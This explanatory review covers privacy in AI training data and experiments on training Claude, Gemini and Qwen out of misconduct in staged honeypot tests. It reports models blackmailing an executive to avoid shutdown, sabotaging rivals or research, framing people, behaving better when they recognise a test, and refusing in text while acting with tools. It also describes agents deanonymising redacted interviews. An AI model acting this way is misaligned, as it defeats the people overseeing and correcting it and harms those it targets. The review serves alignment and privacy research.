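Identifying someone from a redacted transcript used to take patience and skill. In December 2025 Anthropic released redacted transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals about their work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used ordinary language models with web search to link six of 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned specific projects to published work. The models sometimes identified the exact person. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches that survived several rounds of checking, but they had no list of true identities to confirm them against.

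They therefore built a test with known answers. They generated 822 fictional interviews from the public web pages of real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and removed the names. The five best model set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the people. On 143 interviews chosen from those that at least one set-up had solved, Wen and Li then compared ways of hiding the subject:

| Treatment | Average share identified |
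|---|---|
| None beyond the first removal of names | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks names, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| A trained model deletes the most revealing passages | 35.1% |
| Plausible false details replace true ones | 34.2% |

After Presidio's masking, at least one model still identified the subject of 85.3% of these interviews. The clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a role, a project and a span of years, which Presidio isn't designed to mask. False details worked better, preventing every model from identifying the subject in 44 of the 143 interviews. In the rest, some models dismissed inconsistent details as transcription errors.

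These people all had a public presence, so the rates would be lower for most users. But even if the daughter has no website, her brother would not need to search online to recognise a message about their father's dementia, the house and a Sunday deadline.

A wholly generated conversation can still expose somebody if its author builds it around one real person's history, even if the name and town are changed. The author has to change enough other details that together they no longer identify the person, which may spoil the example. If a father's dementia becomes a broken hip, for instance, he can decide for himself where to live, and the original reply is wrong.

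### A formal limit on what one message can reveal

Nobody can list in advance every detail that an attacker might use. Differential privacy avoids the need for a list by limiting how much any one record can change the output of a computation, whatever else the attacker knows. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains a message that the other lacks. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model, and S any set of possible outputs. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

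Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε and δ were both zero, any output would be equally likely with or without the daughter's message, so nobody could learn anything about her message from it. Larger values allow her message more influence. At ε = 1, it can make an output at most about 2.7 times as likely, leaving aside δ, a small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

In 2024, Yu and colleagues used this definition to replace real user messages, which they call instructions, with generated ones. They took the real messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, cleaned them, and kept 180,000 for training. Their total privacy budget was ε = 5.98 with δ at five in ten million. At that ε the multiplier is about 395, so an output with a 1 in 100,000 chance without the daughter's message could have about a 1 in 250 chance with it. This limit is loose, but it describes the worst case, and actual leakage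 may be far smaller.

To see what leaked in practice, they planted six messages with fake phone numbers or addresses in the training data and repeated four of them. A model trained without protection reproduced all four repeated secrets when given the words that came before them, while the private models reproduced none. The test was small, but the result agrees with earlier work on memorisation.

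### A private generator and a noisy count

In the first of the method's two stages, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 13B, an open model from Meta, to write messages like the real ones. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, called its gradient. Their privacy-preserving training method caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total at every step. The cap limits how far any one message can move the model, and the noise hides the message's remaining effect.

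They then sampled a million messages from the trained model. The same guarantee covers anything computed from a private output without looking at the real data again, so they could generate as many messages as they liked and show them to annotators without increasing ε.

The noise also damages the generator, so its messages have a somewhat different mix from the real ones. The second stage corrects the mix:

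1. A standard algorithm uses the generated messages' embeddings to sort them into 1,000 clusters of similar content. One cluster, for instance, held requests for Python code.
2. Each real message adds one vote to the cluster whose centre is nearest.
3. The program adds random noise to every cluster's count.
4. The program samples generated messages from each cluster in proportion to its noisy count.

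In symbols, if h_j is the number of real messages that voted for cluster j, and N is the number of real messages, the cluster's share of the new dataset is

p_j = (h_j + z_j) / N

where z_j is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 10. Adding or removing one real message changes one count by one, which noise of that size hides easily. This stage raised the total ε only from 5.94 to 5.98.

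The noise has the same typical size in every cluster, so it distorts the smallest counts most. An average cluster has 180 votes, and a typical error of 10 changes its share by about 6%. A cluster with two votes ends up at zero or below about 42% of the time, and the program then takes nothing from it. It might also gain ten votes and grow to six times its proper size.

Suppose again that one conversation in 10,000 involves a brother emptying his father's bank account. The 180,000 real messages would include about 18 of these. If they had a cluster to themselves, its noisy count could easily be anything from zero to nearly 40. More likely they would share a cluster with ordinary family quarrels, and we could learn nothing about them from the count. More clusters would separate them better, but each cluster would have fewer votes, so the noise would distort its count more. In the researchers'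 tests, similarity to the real data stopped improving, and sometimes fell, once the number of clusters grew large.

The generator may have left out these messages before the counting starts. Clusters are built from generated text, so a kind of request that the generator never writes has no cluster, and real examples of it count toward the nearest other cluster. Using fewer clusters or adding less noise cannot recover it.

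Dropping small clusters through resampling helps by removing some rubbish. The cluster with the fewest votes held fragments of several scripts and stray symbols. But a count alone is not enough to tell rubbish from a rare and serious request.

### How the generated messages performed

Yu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer every message, real or generated, and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the resulting demonstrations. They also trained a baseline on 180,000 instructions from FLAN, a public collection of language tasks. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 800 held-out real messages with the baseline's answers. The baseline scores 50% by definition.

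| Training messages | ε | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real, no protection | none | 68.9% |
| Real, with private training | 5.94 | 60.7% |
| Generated, not resampled | 5.94 | 62.7% |
| Generated and resampled | 2.91 | 65.6% |
| Generated and resampled | 5.98 | 67.8% |
| Generated and resampled, 300,000 messages | 5.98 | 68.1% |

The paper's main reported gain from resampling, 8.6%, is a relative increase from 62.7% to 68.1%, and the second figure comes from a larger dataset. With 180,000 messages in both datasets, the gain is about 8.1%. Either way, results with the generated messages were within about a point of results with the real ones, and resampling at ε = 2.91 beat no resampling at ε = 5.94, which gives weaker privacy. Training privately on the real demonstrations did worst of the five protected versions, probably because it also has to protect the answers, which are much longer than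 the messages.

GPT-3.5 also wrote the answers for the FLAN baseline, so the large gap between FLAN and the rest must come from the messages. A realistic mix of requests therefore matters, and a private generator can preserve most of it. But matching one service's mix seems to help mainly on that service. The test messages came from the same service as the training messages, and on AlpacaEval, a benchmark assembled from other sources, resampling raised the score only from 70.2% to 71.6%, while real messages reached 74.2%.

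### What later studies added

Later papers build the generator in other ways. *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs* (2025) tries to avoid the computation needed to train very large models privately, and *DP-RFT* (2026) trains the generator by reinforcement learning, with WildChat among its datasets. The more important addition is a harder test of what the generated text contains.

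In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were too easy because a modern model can do well on them without learning anything from the private data. They invented a world of creatures that no model could have read about and wrote roughly 200,000 training texts, with each tested fact appearing in about 200 separate records. They trained a generator, which started as Gemma 3 4B, on these texts and had it write new ones. They then trained a fresh copy of Gemma 3 4B on the generated texts and tested it with questions.

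Without privacy protection, the second model answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. At ε = 10 it answered 3.86% correctly, and at ε = 100, which offers almost no formal protection, it answered only 13.7%. Yet the private texts looked much like the originals. Their score on a standard measure of similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, fell only from 0.83 to 0.73. In a second test on recent news, the model trained on private text at ε = 10 scored 5.79%, worse than the 14.1% it scored with no training.

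Differential privacy is supposed to hide facts that appear in one record, but Liu and colleagues argue that it shouldn't hide a fact that appears in 200. They suspect such facts are lost because of the cap on gradients. The model gives names and numbers low probability, so they produce large gradients, which the cap reduces more than those from common phrases. If so, the method keeps style and subject but loses specific details. Training a model on the original texts with differential privacy did little better, so most of the loss occurs before the generator writes anything.

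This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because Yu and colleagues needed the private data for the kinds of request, while GPT-3.5 supplied the knowledge in the answers. For everyday requests, a demonstration's situation may only need the right style and subject. The loss matters more when the situation involves a local benefit rule, a new drug's street name or how fraudsters approach refugees in Goma. A private generator would probably write a plausible message about fraud but omit the detail that makes it recognisable.

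### What the guarantee leaves out

Yu and colleagues' guarantee covers each message separately, but many people write more than one. If the daughter sent ten messages about her father, the ε for all ten together is up to ten times as large, and a limit of e^59.8 is too high to give useful protection. A guarantee for whole users would need more noise or a cap on how many messages each person contributes. The father has even less protection, because his son and his neighbours may have written about him too.

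The guarantee also applies only to the procedure's output. The company still collects and stores the original messages, where a hacker or a curious employee might read them. The guarantee also doesn't cover the data used to pretrain the generator, and the researchers chose LLaMA partly because its pretraining data was older than the conversations. They also tested several training settings on the real messages, which adds a small privacy loss that the reported ε doesn't include.

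A small ε does not replace permission either. People who refuse to let a company train on their conversations may be worried about exposure, or they may object to working for the company unpaid, and adding noise does not address the second objection.

The procedure can't preserve what the developers remove beforehand. Yu and colleagues kept only the first message of each English conversation, which gave them about 780,000 messages. They then excluded every conversation that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged or that contained a redacted name, which left about 500,000. They trained the generator on what remained after further cleaning, so its training data included none of the flagged requests, and changing ε could not have restored them.

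## Training experiments that compare kinds of demonstration

Developers can find out which demonstrations work by training copies of one model on different datasets and giving every copy the same tests. Kutasov and colleagues made the fullest comparison while trying to remove the blackmail they had seen in Claude 4. Google DeepMind and the SIGMA team have since trained Gemini and Qwen models on related data.

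Many of the tests are honeypot scenarios, staged situations that offer the model a tempting way to misbehave. The best-known ones come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study with public code. In one, the model handles email for a fictional company. It reads that an executive is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. It can threaten to expose him or let the shutdown go ahead.

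### The same conduct with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on situations like those in the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of honeypots, each giving an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They used a language model to filter out every response in which the assistant chose the unethical option. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, totaling 30 million tokens.

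The tests gave Sonnet 4 chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before this training, it misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across the three tests. Afterwards it still misbehaved in 15%, although every demonstration had shown an assistant behaving well in a very similar situation.

The small effect is less surprising given that the responses were "on-policy", meaning that the model had written them itself, and that it already resisted temptation in most runs. Discarding the bad responses leaves text that the model was already fairly likely to write, so training has little to change. The transcripts are also long, about 3,000 tokens each including the prompt, and the decision to behave well may take up only a sentence or two.

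The team next added an instruction to the system prompt while the model wrote its responses, and removed it before training. They tried several instructions on honesty, openness, social norms and deference to people. The best one combined these themes, telling the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The judge again removed any response in which the model did what the scenario tempted it to do. Training on the remaining responses cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%. The results were similar when the team reduced every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples does not explain the gap between 15% and 3%.

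Two published excerpts show how the responses differ. In one, written without an added instruction, an assistant that assesses damage to fishing vessels has a chance to sabotage a faster rival. It spends most of the excerpt on the rival's poor safety record and rejects sabotage in a single sentence near the end, because sabotage would compromise its integrity and carry unpredictable risks. In the other, written with the combined instruction, an assistant under pressure to alter its own performance data starts with its obligations. It says that changing the data would be falsification, agrees that the measure is unfair, and plans to object through the proper channels. Both assistants behave well, but the vessel transcript gives a model far less explanation of why to learn from.

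### Advice to people facing a dilemma

In the "difficult advice" dataset, which includes the power-grid architect's question, the assistant has no tools to misuse and no job of its own to protect, so these conversations barely resemble the tests.

The dataset is 3 million tokens, perhaps two or three thousand demonstrations if the power-grid conversation is typical. Training on it reduced misbehaviour to about the same rate as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues give the rate as zero in their introduction, but their later figures imply about 1%.

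| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Average misbehaviour on three tests |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Honeypots, good conduct only (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Honeypots, with the best added instruction (29 million) | about 3% |
| Honeypots, with added instruction (85 million) | about 1% |
| Advice, full method (3 million) | about 1% |
| Advice, without revising the prompts | 2% |
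| Advice, without rewriting the responses | 19% |

The last two rows come from an ablation, an experiment that leaves out one step at a time. Skipping the revision that made users' messages sound human had no clear effect, since the difference between 1% and 2% is within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite of the assistant's responses removed nearly all the benefit.

This result limits what we can conclude about the effect of the type of situation. The responses in the 19% version gave thoughtful advice, and the model wrote them with part of the constitution in its context. Conversations about other people's ethical problems were therefore not enough by themselves. They did no better than the plain honeypots, although the honeypots had ten times as many tokens.

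It also complicates the comparison between advice and honeypots. The advice responses were rewritten against the constitution, while Kutasov and colleagues describe only a short added instruction and a filter for the honeypot responses. The 28-fold saving therefore comes from a comparison in which both the situation and the way the model wrote the answers changed. Rewriting the honeypot responses in the same way would separate the two, but the team does not report doing that.

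There is stronger evidence that training on the advice data generalises, and it comes from a broader automated assessment. Another model played the user and the environment across many scenarios, and a grader scored the tested model's behaviour. The advice-trained model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on the small and large honeypot sets.

The trained model's reasoning in the blackmail test also resembles advice. Before training, models that chose blackmail often called it a grey area and went ahead for the sake of their assigned goal. In the published excerpt of its reasoning after advice training, the model weighs five options, including blackmail, gossip about the affair and legitimate persuasion, and decides to comply with the shutdown because the company's leaders had authorised it. A single excerpt can't show how often this happens, but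 it suggests how practice at advising others might carry over to the model's own decisions.

### A good score on a familiar test

A low score on a honeypot test is most informative if the developer has not trained the model on similar honeypots. Otherwise, the score may reflect only how the model behaves in situations close to its training data. This concern applies most clearly to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on generated honeypots similar to its tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only other released model that Anthropic trained this way.

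According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the test report published with the model, Sonnet 4.5 took two deceptive actions in about 52,000 runs of the honeypot suite, both with extended reasoning switched off. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only the honeypot training.

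Anthropic also compared Sonnet 4.5's internal activity early and late in its post-training. The researchers split this activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of content. On honeypots like those used in training, the feature for fake or suspicious content grew more than any other, and one for machine-generated text was among the ten that grew most. They measured these features on the prompts alone, so the increase did not come from remarks in the model's answers. The features changed little on ordinary documents.

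The model may therefore have learned in part to behave well in situations that look invented. When the researchers suppressed its internal signs that it was being tested, it misbehaved more in some scenarios. Even then, it did no worse overall than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1, so recognising tests explains only part of its improvement. Features linked to harmful AI characters had also weakened during training, which is some evidence that its conduct really changed.

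For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic replaced the honeypot-like prompts with requests from users who had a convenient but unethical way out of a problem. An early version of the model mentioned being tested less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but by the end of training it did so about as often. Anthropic suspects that teaching the model to think about why users ask things also taught it to consider testing as a possible reason. Suppressing the internal signs of test awareness had less effect this time. Blackmail rose slightly under some versions of the procedure, but research sabotage and framing others did not change.

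Kutasov and colleagues still think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow fault, such as one known trick for getting around a model's rules. If the developer cares only about that trick, a fix that works nowhere else is good enough. Blackmail in a staged office, however, matters mainly as a sign of how the model might act elsewhere, so training it away can remove the sign without fixing the broader problem.

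### Stories and documents

Kutasov and colleagues also tried synthetic document training, which uses generated articles, stories and other texts about the desired behaviour. Unlike a demonstration, a document has no separate situation and response, so the model learns to predict all of it:

loss = − Σ log p(document)

with the sum running over the documents. In a story, the narrator can describe what an AI character notices, what it is tempted to do and why it decides against it, without putting these thoughts in a reply to a user. The model then goes through a short stage of ordinary chat training so that it can hold a conversation.

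The stories were meant to change how a model predicts an AI will behave in a dramatic plot. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which is some evidence that these predictions matter. The training that taught it to behave well as Claude apparently carried over less well to other characters.

In an initial experiment, 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that follows the constitution reduced misbehaviour on the honeypot tests. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. The team later wrote about 12,000 stories whose characters also showed good mental health: they set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to documents about the constitution reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3,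 depending on the test. The researchers don't know whether the psychological skills mattered or whether any stories about a kind, ethical AI would have worked.

Training on a large, well-built set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is much higher than the 22% in the demonstration experiments because it covers only blackmail, in models that had received only generic chat training after the documents. We therefore can't use the two sets of figures to rank documents against advice. A 19% blackmail rate is still very high, though the rate fell as the team added more text, up to about 350 million tokens.

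The researchers made a more direct comparison by turning the documents into chats, in which a user asks about Claude's values and the assistant answers with information from the documents. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it. The two formats gave more similar results on open-ended questions that depended more on judgement. Documents seem to be better at teaching a model facts about how it should behave, while conversations give it practice at behaving that way.

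Google DeepMind saw a similar gap between knowledge and conduct in Gemini 3 Flash. Early models trained on documents could name more of the desired traits when asked about their principles, but did not reliably show them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues noticed that their models answered differently when asked what Claude thought than when asked what "you" thought. This difference remained even in Opus 4.5, so a model can apparently learn what Claude is supposed to believe without fully treating those beliefs as its own.

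In a Haiku-sized model, the benefits of document training lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour, but they may not survive every kind of later training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that documents did not protect a model from the wider misconduct that can follow when it learns to exploit flaws in its scoring. Kutasov and colleagues had not claimed that documents would protect against this.

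### Advice data in Gemini

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Flash in four settings unlike its demonstrations, which were single exchanges, mostly of the difficult-advice kind:

- Gemini plays a therapist while another model, playing a client with delusions, tries to get the therapist to confirm them.
- Gemini works with tools under strong pressure to meet a target by breaking a rule.
- Gemini handles email and faces a threat to its autonomy, as in Anthropic's honeypots, with a chance to do things like leaking information.
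- An auditing model has five turns to make Gemini violate one of the traits it was trained to show, and changes its approach as the conversation goes on.

SFT on the generated conversations improved results in all four settings, by amounts the team describes as mild to significant. Training on documents first helped in most settings and often added to the effect of SFT. General ability stayed roughly the same. The improvement in longer conversations and tool use is useful support for Anthropic's finding because it comes from a different company and model family.

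The experiment mainly compares models trained on the new data with models that were not. It shows that combining generated situations with carefully rewritten answers can help, but not which part is responsible. The team also used the auditing model's results to revise its method, so a good score on that test is less independent than it looks. Some early models lost the ability to use tools, which could look like principled refusal in the rule-breaking test, because a model that can't use the tools may invent a reason for not using them.

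A smaller experiment tested whether the style of the demonstrations mattered. The researchers suspected that answers opening with emotional validation, such as telling users that their feelings made sense, might teach the model to accept delusions. They removed these demonstrations and retrained. The model then opened with validation in 20% of its answers instead of 26%, but it confirmed delusions about as often as before. Removing demonstrations that began by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user reduced such openings from 52% to 41%, again with little effect on delusions. All these models still did much better than one trained without the generated data. The gain in this test therefore did not depend much on either style of opening, although the filtering only made the openings less common.

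### What SIGMA's baselines compare

Zhang and colleagues tested their SIGMA data, built from 935 seed scenarios, on Qwen 3.6-27B. The tests included the public blackmail, leaking and murder scenarios from *Agentic Misalignment*. They also included AgentHarm, which measures how far a model carries out harmful requests that involve tools. AgentHarm has harmless tasks with the same tools to check that the model is still useful. Another test, InstrumentalEval, measures how often a model pursues aims such as avoiding shutdown.

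The researchers trained the same model on three other datasets for comparison. For two of them, Qwen wrote about 15,000 prompts directly from the same list of domains and sources of trouble, without seeds, matched pairs, rubrics or a specification. One followed Deliberative Alignment. As in SIGMA, the model writes its reasoning and answer with the specification in view, then trains on both with the specification removed. The other followed Constitutional AI, in which the model answers first, then criticises and revises its answer against the specification. The third, STAR-1, was an existing set of about 1,900 examples with answers from other models.

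| Training data | Agentic Misalignment, misconduct | AgentHarm, harm score | AgentHarm, harmless tasks | InstrumentalEval, misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 22.6 | 76.6 | 56.6% |
| STAR-1 | 27.2% | 16.3 | 65.3 | 52.6% |
| Plainer prompts, Constitutional AI | 35.3% | 26.0 | 78.3 | 50.0% |
| Plainer prompts, Deliberative Alignment | 11.6% | 15.5 | 71.8 | 22.4% |
| SIGMA | 3.8% | 14.8 | 76.7 | 19.7% |

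SIGMA had the lowest rates of misconduct on all three tests and kept the model's performance on harmless tasks. It also made the model slightly less likely to refuse innocent requests that sound dangerous. Losses elsewhere were small, with accuracy on a set of hard science questions falling from 85.2% to 82.0%. The AgentHarm result is less certain than the fall from 79.1% to 3.8%, because the harm score's 95% intervals overlap slightly, running from about 18 to 28 before training and from 11 to 19 afterwards.

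Plainer prompts, used with Deliberative Alignment, produced about nine-tenths of SIGMA's improvement on Agentic Misalignment. Almost all of the remaining difference was in the blackmail scenario, where the rate was 30% with the plainer prompts and 9% with SIGMA. On AgentHarm's harm score and InstrumentalEval, the two methods' results were too close to tell apart.

We can't tell how much of SIGMA's remaining advantage came from its more elaborate scenarios, because the researchers also selected answers differently for the two methods. SIGMA's demonstrations used the best of 16 answers to each prompt. For Deliberative Alignment, the researchers took one answer and did not filter it, because a pilot had found that all the sampled answers already satisfied the specification. To isolate the effect of the scenarios, they would have to select answers in the same way for both sets of prompts.

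The two baselines with identical prompts give a cleaner comparison because they differ only in how the model produced its reasoning and answers. Misconduct was 35.3% with one and 11.6% with the other. This gap is larger than the one between Deliberative Alignment and SIGMA, which differ in both their prompts and how answers were selected. As in Anthropic's experiments, the answers seem to matter at least as much as the situations. But writing with the specification in view from the start worked better here, whereas Anthropic got its largest gain from rewriting. Rewriting may help only if the model is good at criticism or the first draft already had some guidance.

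Zhang and colleagues also varied how many matched pairs they built from each seed. One attempt per seed, using roughly an eighth of the data, reduced misconduct on Agentic Misalignment to 9.8%. Two attempts reduced it to 1.1%, four to 3.3% and eight to 3.8%. More variations on the same 935 seeds didn't help beyond two attempts per seed, at least on this test. The team did not report results for fewer seeds with the same number of prompts, which would better show the value of varied situations.

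Another experiment compared the first valid draft of each pair with the version that had been checked and revised. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of training the model to copy them. Misconduct was 20.3% with the first drafts and 9.0% with the revised pairs. This is better evidence that careful preparation helps, but the rubrics supplied part of the reward, so the improvement could have come from clearer marking rather than better scenarios.

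### Reasons or better answers

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right generalises better than showing it the action alone. Their strongest evidence is a honeypot experiment with two datasets, both of which showed assistants resisting temptation. Misbehaviour was about 3% after training on answers that discussed ethics and 15% after training on answers that did not. A model that has learned that deceiving people to reach a goal is wrong can apply that whether it is tempted to act against a rival AI or to blackmail someone, while a model that has learned only to leave the rival AI alone may have learned nothing that applies to blackmail.

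Zhang and colleagues similarly found that training on answers written from a specification with only the principles' titles reduced misconduct less than training on answers written from one with full explanations. When they switched off hidden reasoning during the tests, the trained model's rate of misconduct on Agentic Misalignment rose from 3.8% to 38.4%, while the original model's rose only from 79.1% to 84.0%. Much of SIGMA's effect therefore seems to depend on the model reasoning before it acts.

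But the experiments changed more than the presence of reasons. An instruction to be honest, cautious and open can also change a response's tone, its plan and how much attention it gives to other people. The rewrite in the advice dataset could have corrected poor judgement, removed clichés or made the answers more specific. The answers without the rewrite especially count against the simple claim about reasons. They presumably gave reasons too, since the user had asked for advice, but training on them barely reduced misbehaviour. Perhaps the rewrite gave better reasons, but in that case the effect depends on the quality of the reasons and not just their presence.

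In the SIGMA experiments, a specification that expanded its principles with detailed rules worked about as well as one that explained the values behind them. Both did better than one that gave only the principles' titles, which suggests that the titles alone lacked needed detail, whether or not that detail took the form of reasons. Zhang and colleagues also found that the trained model, in one answer, recited clauses of the specification that were no longer in its prompt. A model can learn to recite a principle without understanding it, so even a well-argued answer is weak evidence of how the model reached its decision.

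Other research suggests caution about judging a demonstration by its stated principle. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of four open models, each to follow a single value from Anthropic's constitution. For supervised fine-tuning, they generated 5,000 prompts for each value and kept only the answers that expressed that value. They then tested how each copy's behaviour had changed on the other values, using invented situations in which two values conflict.

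Their measure compares a model's score for a value before training, a, with its score afterwards, a′. If the score rises, the effect is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a)

so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5, because it closes half the remaining gap. If the score falls, they divide the change by a instead. If models learned each principle much as people write it, training on one value should mostly affect others with similar descriptions. The similarity of the descriptions had almost no relation to the effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity in the models' internal activity when they applied the values did much better, at 0.45. Comparing example answers also worked much better than comparing descriptions.

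Liu and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because they did not compare answers that give reasons with answers that don't. But it means that a developer can't tell from the wording of a principle what else a model will learn from demonstrations of it. The developer can predict this better from the answers themselves, but still has to test the trained model.

Observing a finished model does not settle the question either. *AM-Bench* (2026) scores an agent's reasoning separately from its conduct, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved well with full reasoning in 99.5% of scenarios. In several GPT-5 models and Gemini 3 Flash, misconduct came with partial reasoning more often than with full reasoning. But the same training could have produced both the careful reasoning and the good conduct in Sonnet 4.6.

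Diversity has less direct support in these comparisons. The advice dataset, which covers many principles and types of request, beat a larger set of honeypots that all had much the same structure, but its answers were also better prepared, which could also explain the result. Kutasov and colleagues found that making the surroundings of existing requests more varied, by adding tool definitions and richer system prompts, helped in reinforcement learning, but that experiment did not compare demonstrations.

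A direct test of whether ethical explanations improve generalisation would start with the rewritten advice and make a second version of every answer, keeping the recommendation, tone and length but replacing the ethical explanation with practical detail. If training on the original answers still led to much better generalisation, the explanation would be the likely cause. None of these three projects reports such a test. So far, there is good evidence that showing the right action is often not enough and that the rest of the answer can make a very large difference, but weaker evidence that the ethical reasons cause that difference.

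### Invented tests of invented training

Most of these tests are fictional, like the demonstrations. When developers call a test out-of-distribution, they usually mean that it has tools, several turns or a different kind of temptation. But a generated advice request and a staged blackmail plot are both written accounts of a dilemma, with the important facts supplied and a bad option readily available. A model trained on the first could behave well in the second and still fail to notice a dilemma that arises halfway through a routine spreadsheet task.

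Zhang and colleagues ran each of their three Agentic Misalignment scenarios 300 times, which gives precise rates for those scenarios but little evidence about how the model would behave in others. Their model came out in April 2026, after the tests were public, so its pretraining data may have included discussions of them. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail study.

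The public scenarios are also becoming less useful with age. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and corporate-espionage scenarios with four current models, none took the harmful action. The paper attributes this to how long the scenarios have been public and calls for harder, less familiar ones. In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic says it no longer relies on its honeypot suite as the main evidence about this kind of risk, because models so often recognise it as a test.

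In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic explored a wider range of simulated workplaces where an agent's failure could plausibly do harm. Newer models had improved substantially on the original blackmail tests, but Anthropic still found concerning behaviour in these simulations.

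## Training experiments with missing or unbalanced situations

Blackmail by Claude 4 led Anthropic to ask what its training data had left out. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: training on good conduct might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, the behaviour might have been a side effect of training on other skills, or it might have come from the lack of good-conduct data involving tools. That lack had not mattered while people mostly used the models for chat.

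The researchers attributed the blackmail to the gap in training partly because misconduct fell during reinforcement learning, even in a model that had none of their new data. If reinforcement learning had been causing the blackmail, more of it should have increased the misconduct. Better demonstrations and documents also helped while the rest of the training stayed the same. This is weaker evidence, because adding something can fix a problem that its absence didn't cause. The advice dataset, which nearly eliminated the blackmail, also contains no tools, so the model could learn at least some of what it lacked from plain conversation.

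### Tools that nobody uses

Another experiment addressed the gap more directly. The team started with reinforcement learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to talk the model out of its rules, usually with a short system prompt or none. In a second version, they kept each user's message unchanged but added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances meant to make the harmful request acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request, and the model was always talking to a human user. Models trained with some of the altered tasks in the mix still improved faster on the honeypot tests than models trained only on the original ones. The team calls the gain "small but significant" in its results, though in its introduction it describes a substantial reduction.

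An unused tool probably helps because every example of good conduct in the plain tasks comes with no tools and little or no system prompt, so a model that behaves well only in those conditions scores as highly as one that behaves well everywhere. The altered tasks break the link between good conduct and those conditions. But the team changed the tools and the system prompts together, so we don't know which mattered more. We also don't know how large the effect would be for SFT demonstrations.

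Other researchers have found the same split between chat and tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that they sometimes refused a request in words but carried it out with a tool. This happened with up to 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal that accompanies refusals in chat was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe tool calls in four of the models, so its weakness can't be the whole explanation. *Mind the GAP* (2026) proposes that writing text and choosing a tool are partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly affected the writing of text. In one of its comparisons, prompts that stressed safety made models refuse more often in text but didn't make their tool calls any safer.

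Sometimes a situation is missing from training by mistake. While testing early versions of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that a harmful system prompt could override the model's usual refusals. When the system prompt told them to run a medical advice app that sold sham products, for example, these versions complied almost every time. The company discovered that it had left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It doesn't think the omission was the only cause, and fixing the problem took several changes to the training. On tests like the medical app, the final model complied at the much lower rate of previous Claude models.

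### A game with seven rules

A production dataset has too many gaps to study one at a time, so Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a small invented world in which they could control what was missing. They wanted to know whether synthetic document training, which they call midtraining, can make up for situations that the demonstrations lack.

In their game, Dispatch, an AI clerk assigns trading crews to sea voyages. Each crew has a skill level, specialties, a work record and a price. The clerk can pursue profit and pick the cheapest crew, or follow a charter that never mentions price. Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a voyage if

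- its skill is at least equal to the voyage's difficulty,
- it has made fewer than three voyages this week, and
- it has the specialty that the voyage requires, if any.

Among the crews that qualify, the voyage goes to the one with the fewest voyages this year. A tie goes to the crew that has waited longest since its last voyage, then to the one with the most deferrals this quarter and finally, under the seventh clause, to the one with the lowest registry rank.

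The models first trained on invented memos, manuals and incident reports about clerks who follow the charter, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. They then had a short course of general chat training, followed by 8,192 demonstrations in which a user lists the voyages and crews and the assistant typically replies with one line naming its choice. Control models went through the same stages with ordinary text in place of the charter documents.

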